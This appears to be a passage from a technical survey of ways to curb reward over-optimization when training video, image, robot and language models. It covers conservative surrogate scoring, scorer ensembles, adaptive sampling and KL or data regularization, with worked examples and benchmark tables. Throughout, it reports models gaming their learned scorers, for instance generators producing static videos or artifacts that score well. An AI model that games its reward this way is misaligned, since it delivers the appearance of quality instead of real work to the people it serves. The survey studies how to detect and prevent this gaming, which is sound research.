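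The check is also most useful for failures that are already fairly common. The first drawer policy produced 72 wrong-object failures in 512 attempts, enough for a reasonable average. A failure with a 1% rate would appear about five times in that many attempts, and one that the policy discovers only during training would not appear at all. Re-rendering also needs a simulator that can move objects and draw the scene again. The team could use the repaired policies on a real robot because they had trained them in simulation, but re-rendering isn't possible for a robot that learns entirely in the real world.

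### Extending the check to generated video

The check should also work for video generators, although this extends the robot results and *CriticHack* did not test it. Static clips are a natural outcome class because several scorers favour them and software can detect them by measuring movement between frames. A developer would use the initial generator to make a batch of videos for each prompt, label the static ones, and compare their average score with that of the rest of the batch. Comparing within prompts matches GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean score. Static clips should count as failures only where the prompt calls for movement, since stillness may be correct in a video of a mountain lake.

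In the anchored run that Su and colleagues recorded, 23 of the generator's 72 test videos were already static before training. Scoring those 23 against the 49 moving ones would have tested, with little effort, whether the rule could predict the loss of motion.

The check uses the generator's own static clips, which may differ from artificially frozen copies. This difference may explain why training on the composite metric that Li and colleagues tested reduced motion in one generator but increased it in another. The second generator's low-motion videos may have had other faults that lowered their scores. The check would detect this, but a test with frozen copies would miss it because it holds everything except motion equal.

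Outcomes may also compete across prompts. The stacking policy made one choice of position for both decoys, and a video generator may similarly learn to make videos stiller in general. If static clips score well on landscape prompts and slightly badly on action prompts, the combined effect could still reduce motion in the action videos. A developer could look for this by running the check on all prompts together as well as on each type.

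The check could also help to set the weights when training uses several scorers. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, combining rewards in GRPO amounts to adding their weighted advantages. Suppose static clips have an average advantage of +0.4 from an image-quality scorer and −0.9 from a motion scorer. If the first has a weight of 1, the total is negative only when the second has a weight above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. At a weight of 0.3, the total would be +0.13, and the check would show that adding the motion scorer had not been enough to make it negative.

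For best-of-N sampling, Shapira and colleagues show that the quantity to compare is the average of u^(N−1) rather than the average score. Here u is the fraction of the initial policy's outputs that score no higher than the given output. With N = 100, u^(N−1) is .37 for an output at the 99th percentile and .00003 for one at the 90th. Static clips that consistently score well but never reach the top would therefore become rarer under best-of-100 sampling, even if light training on the same scorer made them more common.

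## Training a scorer that does not overrate unfamiliar inputs

Re-rendering fixes one failure that the developer has identified. A more general remedy is to train the scorer to give low scores to any input unlike its training data. Engineers call such a surrogate conservative. A well-known example is the conservative objective model (COM), which Trabucco and colleagues developed for offline design.

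### How conservative objective models work

An ordinary surrogate learns only from measured designs, so its training does little to control the scores it gives elsewhere. COM training adds the designs that a search would find. At each training step, the method picks a design x from the dataset and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. The resulting design x_T usually has a higher score than x, but nobody has measured it. The training step then lowers the score of x_T while still fitting the measured designs. The loss is

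α · (E[f̂(x_T)] − E[f̂(x)]) + ½ · E[(f̂(x) − y)²],

where y is the measured value of x and α is the weight of the penalty. Subtracting the average score of the dataset designs stops the penalty from simply pulling all scores down together.

COM training resembles adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the developer of a classifier knows the right label for the altered image. COM training has no true value for x_T, so it relies on the assumption that a high score away from the data is probably a mistake.

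The weight α is hard to choose without new measurements. If it is too small, the surrogate still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues therefore set a limit τ on the average gap instead:

E[f̂(x_T)] − E[f̂(x)] ≤ τ.

During training, α rises while the gap is above τ and falls while it is below. The team first rescaled the measured values to a standard deviation of 1, so that τ means the same thing in every task. With τ = 0.5, the designs found by the search can outscore the dataset by an average of half a standard deviation before α rises. The team used this value for all continuous tasks and τ = 2 for all discrete ones.

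The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps. Matching the number of steps keeps the search roughly within the region where training has lowered the scores.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the average score of the designs found during training is no higher than their average true quality. The surrogate can still overrate individual designs. They also assume that true quality changes at a limited rate, that the surrogate can change much faster, and that the network behaves like an extremely wide one, whose training is close to linear. The rule for τ doesn't guarantee a large enough α, because α stops rising once the gap reaches τ, even if the surrogate still overrates those designs.

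### A worked example

In the earlier example, true quality is x − x²/4 and the surrogate is a straight line, θx. The designer has measured one design, at x = 1, with a value of 0.75. An ordinary fit gives θ = 0.75 and predicts 2.25 at x = 3, where the true value is only 0.75.

Penalizing the design at x = 3 makes the loss 2αθ + ½(θ − 0.75)², which is minimized at θ = 0.75 − 2α. With α = 0.25, the prediction at x = 3 falls to the correct 0.75, but the prediction at x = 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The slope is still positive, so the surrogate's predictions still increase with x. Raising α to 0.375 would make the line flat, and raising it further would send the search away from the true peak at x = 2.

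The penalty helps here because it slows the search. If the search has enough steps to go from x = 1 to x = 3 on the ordinary surrogate, the same number of steps reaches only x = 1.67 with the penalty, because the slope is a third as steep. Real COM training also moves the penalized design as the surrogate changes. If each update treats that design as fixed, training with α = 0.25 settles at θ = 0.45.

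| Surrogate | θ | End of search | Score there | Truth there | Truth after twice as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Penalty fixed at x = 3 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Penalty where the search ends | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Both penalized surrogates lead to designs close to the best possible value of 1. The exact match between the score and the true value in the last row is a coincidence. With twice as many steps, the search on that surrogate overshoots to x = 3.4, where the score is 1.53 but the true value is only 0.51.

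### Results on design benchmarks

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from *Design-Bench*. The tasks cover superconductors, a glowing protein, two kinds of genetic sequence, the bodies of two simulated robots, and the weights of a neural network that controls a third robot. Each method proposed 128 designs per task. The table gives normalized averages over the seven tasks for the best and the median of the 128 designs.

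| Method | Best design | Median design |
|---|---|---|
| COM | 0.985 | 0.590 |
| Gradient ascent on the mean of several surrogates | 0.852 | 0.528 |
| Gradient ascent on the minimum of several surrogates | 0.829 | 0.529 |
| Gradient ascent on one ordinary surrogate | 0.750 | 0.464 |

COMs clearly lead when methods are compared by their best design. The median is more relevant to a video generator, and a method based on generative models comes close to COMs on that measure, at 0.574.

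The median results also show that conservatism can lower scores. The median COM design scored 0.386 on superconductors and 0.497 on DNA binding, against 0.476 and 0.609 for ordinary gradient ascent. On the two robot-body tasks it scored higher, with 0.519 and 0.885 against 0.134 and 0.509. The median COM design was not clearly better than the best design already in the dataset on any of the four continuous tasks. The method seems better at avoiding bad proposals than at making most proposals good.

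COMs were also less sensitive to the length of the search. Ordinary gradient ascent could do well with a hand-picked number of steps, but its designs got worse if the search continued, and an offline designer has no measurements for deciding when to stop. Larger values of τ made the search more stable, even though they allow more over-prediction.

One weakness of the benchmark is that three of its seven "ground truths" are learned models: a random forest for superconductors and neural networks for the protein and RNA tasks. The two networks' predictions have rank correlations of about 0.85 and 0.86 with held-out data. For the RNA task, the team replaced the measured values in the training data with the network's predictions because the two disagreed too much.

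Other tasks show little difference between the methods. On the protein task, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865. The DNA-binding task has an exact ground truth because it uses measurements of every possible sequence. But ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.977 out of 1 on it, ahead of the COM's 0.945. The best evidence for COMs therefore comes from the simulated robots.

*Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Sotirov, Paine and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same penalty to surrogates built from quantum circuits. The tests used toy functions with 10 to 30 data points. On a function with many local peaks, the penalty helped to avoid very poor solutions, and both parts of it were needed.

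### Whether order matters more than accuracy

The squared error in the COM loss trains the surrogate to match measured values, but a search doesn't need those values. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* that adding a constant to every score leaves the best design unchanged. They train surrogates to match the slope of the true function instead.

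*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* argues for training on order. Its method takes the top fifth of the dataset and pairs these designs mostly with designs from the rest. For a pair in which design a is better than design b, the loss is

max(0, 0.4 − (f̂(a) − f̂(b))),

which is zero once a outscores b by at least 0.4. About a tenth of the pairs come from within the top fifth. After training, the method rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because a ranking loss doesn't fix their scale and the scale affects the size of the search steps.

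This method had the best average rank, 1.6, among seven recent methods on five *Design-Bench* tasks. The runner-up, with an average rank of 2.6, also trains on order. But the differences in scores were small. On the longer of two DNA tasks, the two methods scored 0.686 and 0.675, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

The paper's theoretical case is also weaker than it looks. It compares an upper limit on ranking mistakes after training on order with one after training on values, but only the limit for training on order includes a term for the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs. Training on order doesn't remove this mismatch, and in the paper's test on a two-dimensional function, ranking mistakes became more common further from the data.

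*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where a surrogate has to be accurate and reviews proofs that good average accuracy isn't enough. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a learner can predict almost all values well, and anyone who knows the function can easily find its minimum. Yet no algorithm given only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is less than about 0.5 above the minimum. The position of the minimum depends on how the variables are grouped, and the samples don't reveal the parts of the grouping that matter.

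Qian and colleagues prove that, for several kinds of search, it is enough for the scorer to be accurate along the search path. This supports the COM approach of training on designs that the search finds, although a COM only lowers the scores of these designs and doesn't learn their true values.

Preference models for video already learn from rankings. If the ranking argument is right, developers should also include more comparisons between excellent videos and clearly worse ones. But learning from rankings doesn't by itself make a scorer conservative. In the worked example, every surrogate with a positive θ ranks all designs between 0 and 2 correctly but leads the search past the peak. A comparison between a design at x = 2 and one at x = 4 would reveal the problem. Training pairs for video should therefore include the kinds of video that strong optimization produces.

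### Using several scorers

Developers can also recognize unfamiliar inputs by training several scorers and checking where they disagree. Scorers trained from different random weights, or on different samples of the data, tend to agree on inputs near the training data and disagree on inputs far from it. A developer can use the mean of their scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The table shows made-up scores from three scorers, with the standard deviation as the penalty.

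| Video | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Poor, overrated by two scorers | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Motionless, overrated by all three | 0.85, 0.84, 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The mean ranks the poor video above the ordinary one, but the minimum and the penalty correct this order. None of the three methods corrects the score of the motionless video, because the scorers all rate it similarly.

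Shared errors limit what an ensemble can do. Suppose each scorer's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of the mean of M scorers then has a variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If ρ is 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the typical error by 23%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 29%. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that the scorers don't share, which has a variance of σ²(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, the scorers differ from one another by only about 0.32σ, but their mean is typically off by at least 0.95σ.

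In experiments with language models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, reduced over-optimization in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not stop policies from exploiting errors that all the members shared.

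Image scorers share errors too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that combining several rewards only partly prevented exploitation, and that training on many different reward models led to images with visible artifacts. Even scorers from different teams can have the same weakness, as Robometer and RoboReward did with the wrong drawer. An ensemble is therefore more useful if its members make different kinds of errors, for example by pairing a motion scorer with a still-image scorer.

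### Tests on image generators

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test of a conservative visual reward. Its method, BRAID, replaces the predicted score r̂(x) with r̂(x) − ĝ(x), where ĝ(x) estimates how wrong the prediction might be. If the true error is never larger than ĝ(x), the reduced score never exceeds the true score.

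One version trains several networks on resampled data and uses their lowest prediction as the score. The other subtracts a penalty that grows as an image's features become less like those in the training data.

The team trained the scorers on AVA, a collection of photographs with aesthetic ratings, and used them to tune the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts such as "cat" and "dog". The conservative and ordinary runs used the same KL penalty, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scorer. Both conservative versions did better than the ordinary scorer on the team's measure of true quality, although the paper shows these results only as plots.

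The experiment also shows why a KL penalty can't replace a conservative scorer. The penalty keeps the generator close to images it could already make, but the rating data may not cover all of those images. For example, a generator that can produce both photographs and paintings could drift toward paintings with only a small increase in KL distance, and a scorer trained on photographs may overrate them.

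The team's measure of true quality was itself a learned aesthetic scorer, and it gave high scores even to near-identical images that didn't match the prompt. So they had a vision-language model check that each image contained the requested object, and set the score to zero if it didn't. They also used a limited number of checks against this measure to choose settings such as the penalty strength, so the test wasn't fully offline. Because all the scorers in the ensemble used the same CLIP image features, they could all miss a flaw that those features don't capture.

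A cheaper approach makes an existing scorer more cautious without retraining it. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace an image's score with the lowest score among very similar images. They estimate it with one step against the gradient:

r(x − ρ · ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖),

where ρ is the size of the step. They also apply the same idea to small changes in the generator's weights. The method targets narrow peaks in the score, where tiny changes to the pixels raise it without improving the picture. In one training run, the sharper these peaks became, the lower the images scored on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67.

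On one set of prompts, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the AlignProp method lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With Kim and Sim's change, PickScore rose to 21.53. The score used in training was also higher with the change (32.02) than with AlignProp alone (24.93), so part of the benefit may come from steadier optimization rather than less exploitation. Most of the evidence comes from learned scorers, and Kim and Sim consider their study with 17 human raters too small for firm conclusions.

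This method can't fix broad errors. In the worked example, the lowest score within a distance ρ of x is θ(x − ρ). This has the same slope as θx, so the search would go just as far past the peak. A general tendency to score still videos higher is probably also a broad error.

A short search found no test of the COM loss on an image or video scorer, and no test of BRAID or Kim and Sim's method on video. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites SoliReward, a method meant to make video reward models less vulnerable to reward hacking and to noise in human annotations.

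### Training on examples of failure

Developers can also train the scorer on hard negatives, which are bad examples that it might otherwise overrate. Unlike the negatives that COM training finds automatically, these come with labels, but they cover only the failures that developers thought of.

Lee and colleagues made examples of partial success and failure for RoboReward from recordings of robots completing tasks. A vision-language model first described each video, and a language model then wrote instructions that the robot had carried out only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf earns partial credit, while an instruction to clean the pot earns none. They also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points. A final automatic check removed examples whose grades didn't fit the video.

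To see how much these examples helped, they trained the smaller RoboReward model (4 billion parameters) on different mixtures of data. The table gives the average error in grades. RoboArena, one part of the benchmark, contains natural successes and failures graded by people.

| Training data | Error on whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Original recordings only | 1.450 | 0.797 |
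| Original and relabelled recordings | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Original, relabelled and clipped recordings | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the artificial failures made the model worse overall than the base model. This is not surprising, since every original recording outside RoboArena was a success with a grade of 5. Only training on the full mixture improved on the base model.

However, the rest of the benchmark comes from the same relabelling and clipping as the training examples, followed by human checks, so the overall improvement partly reflects the similarity between the training and test examples. On RoboArena's natural failures, the artificial examples made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues didn't train robot policies in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the examples make a scorer harder to exploit.

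The larger RoboReward model, trained on the full mixture, still gave many false success signals in the dish-rack experiment. Some relabelled instructions may be too easy to reject, like Robometer's mismatched ones. A clipped video shows a successful attempt cut short, which looks different from an attempt on the wrong object. The most useful negative examples are probably close to what an optimized policy would do.

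Image-model developers also penalize known failures directly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trains a small scorer, ArtifactReward, on a curated set of images to recognize artifacts. The paper reports that adding this scorer to the existing reward produces more realistic images and less reward hacking.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) distinguishes failures visible in a single image, such as unrequested garbled text, from gradual drift. To detect drift, it compares each new image with the original base model's image for the same prompt. A video developer could use the same comparison to detect a loss of motion.

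### Adapting the conservative loss to video

No published test shows how best to apply the COM loss to a video preference model. A natural version would keep the usual preference loss and add the COM limit:

minimize −E[log σ(r_winner − r_loser)], subject to E[r(found video) − r(starting video)] ≤ τ.

Each found video comes from optimizing a starting video, or the generator that made it, for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all scores changes neither part, so the scorer doesn't need a natural zero.

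A developer can search for overrated videos by changing either pixels or latents. Gradient ascent on the pixels is simple, but it may produce faint noise patterns that the generator would never make. Training the scorer to rate these patterns lower would not necessarily lower its scores for motionless videos. Changing the latents makes more sense when the scorer takes latents as input, since the generator's training can raise scores in the same way.

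Changing the generator's weights or its starting noise produces videos that the generator can actually make. Kim and Sim found that changing either the images or the weights helped and that changing both worked best, but they made only small changes. To find broad errors, a developer would probably have to run a short trial of the real training and collect the videos it produces. Running fifty generator updates for every scorer update would take a great deal of compute, so the trial would have to supply videos for many scorer updates. Repeating the trial during the main run would amount to refitting the scorer on the generator's current outputs, as *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) does with an adversarially trained scorer.

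The developer also has to decide which of the found videos to penalize. COM training penalizes them all, but some optimized videos are better, as human judges confirmed for HunyuanVideo's motion. People could compare a sample of the found videos with their starting points. The developer could add each pair to the preference data, as a hard negative if the found video is worse or as an ordinary win if it is better. The limit τ would then apply only to videos that nobody has judged.

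The starting videos should come from the initial generator rather than real footage. If the penalized videos are all generated and the others are all real, the scorer can satisfy the limit by learning to tell real from generated video, without learning which generated videos are better. Comparing videos within a prompt also suits GRPO, where only score differences within a group matter.

The right τ also depends on the scale of the scores. COM's value of 0.5 is in standard deviations of measured quality, so it doesn't carry over directly to a preference model. In such a model, a lead of 1 point means a predicted 73% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 0.5 means 62%. A developer can therefore choose τ by the win rate it corresponds to, or divide the scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of the initial generator's videos.

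A fixed penalty weight is riskier with a preference loss than with squared error. Suppose again that the scorer is θx, with a winner at x = 1, a loser at x = 0, and a found video at x = 3 that started from the winner. The loss with a fixed weight is log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 2αθ. At α = 0.25, its minimum is at θ = 0, so the scorer no longer distinguishes the winner from the loser. At α = 0.5 or more, there is no minimum, and training keeps lowering θ even after the loser outscores the winner. With squared error, the same weights gave a finite θ because that loss gets steeper as predictions move away from the data. A limit of τ = 0.5 instead stops training at θ = 0.25, which still ranks the pair correctly.

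Finally, the developer has to choose how far the generator may move during the main run. COM uses the same number of steps in training and in the final search, but a generator's update count is a poor measure of distance because learning rates and batch sizes vary. The developer could instead measure how far the generator moved in the trial runs, for example by its KL distance under the same optimizer, and stop the main run at about that distance. The scorer has not been trained against the videos a generator produces beyond that point.

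## Keeping the search near data the scorer knows

A developer can also leave the scorer unchanged and restrict the search to candidates like those in the scorer's training data. Brookes and colleagues built conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), a protein design method, on this idea. CbAS uses a generative model to represent the known proteins as a probability distribution, then samples from the part of that distribution where the surrogate predicts high brightness.

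### Conditioning by adaptive sampling

Let p₀(x) be a generative model of the surrogate's training designs, so that p₀ is high for familiar designs and low for strange ones. Let S be the event that a design's quality exceeds a threshold γ. The surrogate has to give a spread as well as a prediction, and together they determine P(S|x), the chance that design x passes. If the surrogate predicts 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, that chance is 84%. CbAS aims to sample from

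p(x|S) ∝ p₀(x) · P(S|x).

Drawing from p₀ and keeping the designs that pass would take far too long. If one design in a million passes, a batch of 100 will almost never contain one. CbAS therefore begins with an easy threshold and raises it, using a second generative model q that starts as a copy of p₀:

1. Draw 100 designs from q and score them with the surrogate.
2. Set γ to a high percentile of these scores, such as the 90th, but never lower it.
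3. Give each design the weight p₀(x)/q(x) · P(S|x).
4. Refit q to the weighted designs and repeat.

If the surrogate gives a design a 0.9 chance of passing, but the design is 100 times rarer under p₀ than under q, its weight is 0.9/100 = 0.009. A design with only a 0.3 chance of passing that is equally common under both has a weight of 0.3, so the refit counts it about 33 times as heavily.

The density ratio also stops drift from building up. The designs are sampled from q, so dividing by q(x) cancels the bias from earlier refits. Without the ratio, every refit would multiply in P(S|x) again. With a fixed threshold, five refits would favor a design with P(S|x) = 0.9 over an equally familiar one with P(S|x) = 0.3 by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. With the ratio, the factor stays at 3. Brookes and colleagues point out that a KL limit on each update doesn't prevent this buildup, because many small steps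 can add up to a large move.

CbAS can still over-optimize if the final threshold γ is too strict. In the earlier example, a design's surrogate score is x, its true quality is x − x²/4, and x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the initial designs. If the surrogate is certain of its predictions, CbAS keeps exactly the designs that score above γ.

| Threshold γ | Share of p₀ that passes | Average score | Average truth |
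|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 4.23 | −0.25 |

### The protein experiment

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on a dataset of fluorescent proteins. They needed a ground-truth brightness for any sequence a method might propose, so they used the predictions of a regression model fitted to 34,256 measured proteins. They then trained the surrogates on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth, so every method had to look for proteins brighter than any the surrogate had seen. The surrogates were a single neural network and ensembles of 5 and 20 networks. All three surrogates were badly biased on the brighter proteins.

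The team compared CbAS with seven other methods, allowing each run 10,000 sequences or gradient steps. Three of the other methods had no model of the known data and moved into regions where the surrogate's predictions were wrong, so their highest-scoring sequences were not the brightest. One of these, DbAS, weights sequences by P(S|x) alone and differs from CbAS mainly in leaving out the density ratio. CbAS reached the highest true brightness. The paper gives these results as plots. The ground truth was itself a fitted model, so the experiment shows how well the methods work with a biased surrogate but not whether the proteins would glow.

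### When the reference is the initial generator

The KL penalty in visual training has a similar effect to CbAS, because its ideal result also multiplies a reference distribution by a factor that rises with the score, e^(f̂(x)/β). When errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous score can dominate the result under a KL penalty. CbAS prevents this because its factor can't exceed 1.

More importantly, the two methods use different references. In CbAS, p₀ describes the surrogate's training data, so the surrogate's predictions may be unreliable where p₀ is low. In visual training, p₀ is usually the initial generator, so it describes what that generator tends to make. If a developer uses VideoAlign to train a generator newer than those that produced VideoAlign's training videos, the KL distance starts at zero, but the new generator's videos may already be unlike the ones VideoAlign was trained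 on.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much this matters for language models. They modelled which next tokens the reward model's training data support, and called an answer unsupported if it contained any other token. They paired answers produced during training with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a stronger gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, and unsupported answers became more common as training went on. Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and doesn't change the values of other tokens, so the policy can move far from its starting point as long as it stays within the reward model's data. A video scorer would need another test of familiarity, such as distance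 from its training videos in some feature space.

Uehara and colleagues argue for using both references, and their theory shows what each contributes. Take any generator π that a developer might hope to match. If the scorer's error never exceeds its own estimate, their method's true quality falls short of π's by at most

α · KL(π ‖ p₀) + 2√C · G.

Here α is the weight of the KL penalty and G is the typical size (root mean square) of the scorer's estimated error on its training data. C is the largest ratio, across all kinds of candidate, between how often π produces that kind and how often it appears in the scorer's data. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and G = 0.01, the second term is 0.02 if π matches the data but 0.2 if C is 100. A small KL distance from the initial generator doesn't reduce this term. A penalty based on the scorer's data can't replace the KL penalty either, because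 it doesn't use what the pretrained generator has learned about valid images or sequences.

### Why a stable KL distance can hide damage

A KL penalty toward the starting model is still the most common restraint in training on human preferences, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For a video generator, developers usually compute it by comparing the trained network's predictions with the initial network's at each denoising step. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) does this and takes a low, stable KL distance as a sign that the updates are under control.

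However, Ye, Zheng and colleagues found in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) that videos can deteriorate while the KL distance stays stable. They trained Nvidia's Cosmos2.5 video generator with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO with a KL penalty, and varied the penalty's weight β from 0.001 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, the videos eventually developed noise textures. The penalty compares the trained network's predictions with the initial network's on half-finished videos from the trained generator. Once those videos look unlike the initial network's training data, the initial network's predictions are unreliable, so close agreement between the networks no longer shows that a video is realistic. Small differences at each step can also add up over the denoising process.

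Their alternative, DDRL, drops this comparison. The generator keeps training on real videos with its original denoising loss while it learns from the scorer. In theory, this gives the same reweighting formula, with the distribution of real videos in place of p₀.

After a 256-iteration run, blind voters preferred DDRL's videos in 32% of comparisons with the untuned generator and preferred the untuned generator's in 16%. For DanceGRPO and two Flow-GRPO runs, they preferred the trained generator in 4–8% of comparisons and the untuned one in 32–84%. The team then halved the training time to give the other methods a better chance. The table gives results for the smaller generator, with VideoAlign as the scorer. The vote gap is the percentage of voters who preferred a given version minus the percentage who preferred DDRL.

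| Training | Score, from text | Vote gap | Score, from an image | Vote gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO, no KL penalty | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |

DanceGRPO had the highest scores but lost to DDRL in the votes. The KL penalty kept the score from rising, and voters still preferred DDRL's results. For videos made from text alone, though, both methods lost to DDRL by smaller margins than the untuned generator did, so short training probably helped there too. The full study collected about 9,600 votes from 15 people, half of whom were authors of the paper.

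In a test on images, Ye and colleagues replaced the real data with pictures from the initial generator. DDRL and the KL penalty then had the same reference and differed mainly in where training measures the distance from it. Text-rendering accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82 with DDRL and to 0.85 with the KL penalty, but voters preferred DDRL's images by 22 points. DDRL also used a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of where the distance is measured.

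Training a generator on real videos doesn't guarantee that it won't over-optimize its scorer. Su and colleagues anchored their generator to real videos, and it still lost much of its motion. However, their scorer worked on latents, and their run was about four times as long as the longest that Ye and colleagues report for this comparison.

### Penalizing only suspicious samples

A uniform penalty also slows learning on outputs that the scorer judges correctly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose scores look least trustworthy. To find them, it takes the share of the batch that each image beats on the training scorer and subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training scorer but only 20% and 30% on the others gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. If it instead beats 90% and 80%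 on the others, it gets 0.10 and probably avoids the penalty.

GARDO makes three other changes. It replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator at least every 100 updates. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, to reward variety. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because this division magnifies meaningless differences when the scores in a group are close.

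He and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text and, separately, to follow prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3, which was not used in training, serves as a rough check on image quality. All the trained versions in the table omit the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Object accuracy | HPSv3 |
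|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO learned as much as training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in quality. On the object task, its HPSv3 score was still below the initial generator's and well below the score from training with a uniform penalty. The paper also reports gains on other measures, but these are weaker evidence because two of them, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are also used to select which images to penalize, and the diversity measure uses the same image features as the bonus for variety.

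He et al. consider the dependence on extra scorers their method's main limitation and leave open whether the method can scale to video. Running the extra scorers could take considerable computing power, since Ye et al. already needed a server with 512 GPUs just to compute rewards. The extra scorers would also have to make different mistakes. Checking VideoAlign against VideoScore might not flag a static video, because both tend to overlook missing motion.

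Replacing the reference has the weakness that Brookes and colleagues described for per-update limits. The generator stays close to its recent versions but can drift any distance from the original, so a developer who uses GARDO should also track that distance.

### Evidence that caution can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that keeping a model closer to a reference early in training can make reward hacking worse later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on preference data at three settings of β, where a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, using the average of three small reward models as the score and the share of correct answers as the ground truth. They measured the damage by adding up how far the score exceeded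 accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value.

| β in the first stage | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Three conditions are too few to establish a trend. If β had no effect, the damage values would still come out in this order one time in six. The second stage also had a penalty whose weight grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The damage measure ignores periods when relative accuracy exceeded the relative score, which was most of the time. In the low-β run the gap reached −3 million, which suggests that the starting score was close to zero, making the ratio unstable.

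The results also don't support the proposed explanation, which is that a high β narrows the model's range of answers and so moves them away from the reward models' training data. All three versions had nearly the same entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are), and the high-β answers lay slightly closer to that data. The paper's appendix also contradicts the explanation by deriving that entropy should rise with β. The study is therefore weak evidence that caution causes reward hacking, and it did not test images or video. Its most useful observation for visual training is that the reward models disagreed more about answers closer to their training data, so closeness alone doesn't make a score reliable.

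### Blocked improvements and familiar errors

A strict constraint can block real improvement. He and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts that asked for one to nine objects and also tested it on prompts that asked for ten. Object counts are easier to check than beauty or general preference.

| Training | Correct, 1–9 objects | Correct, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
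| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

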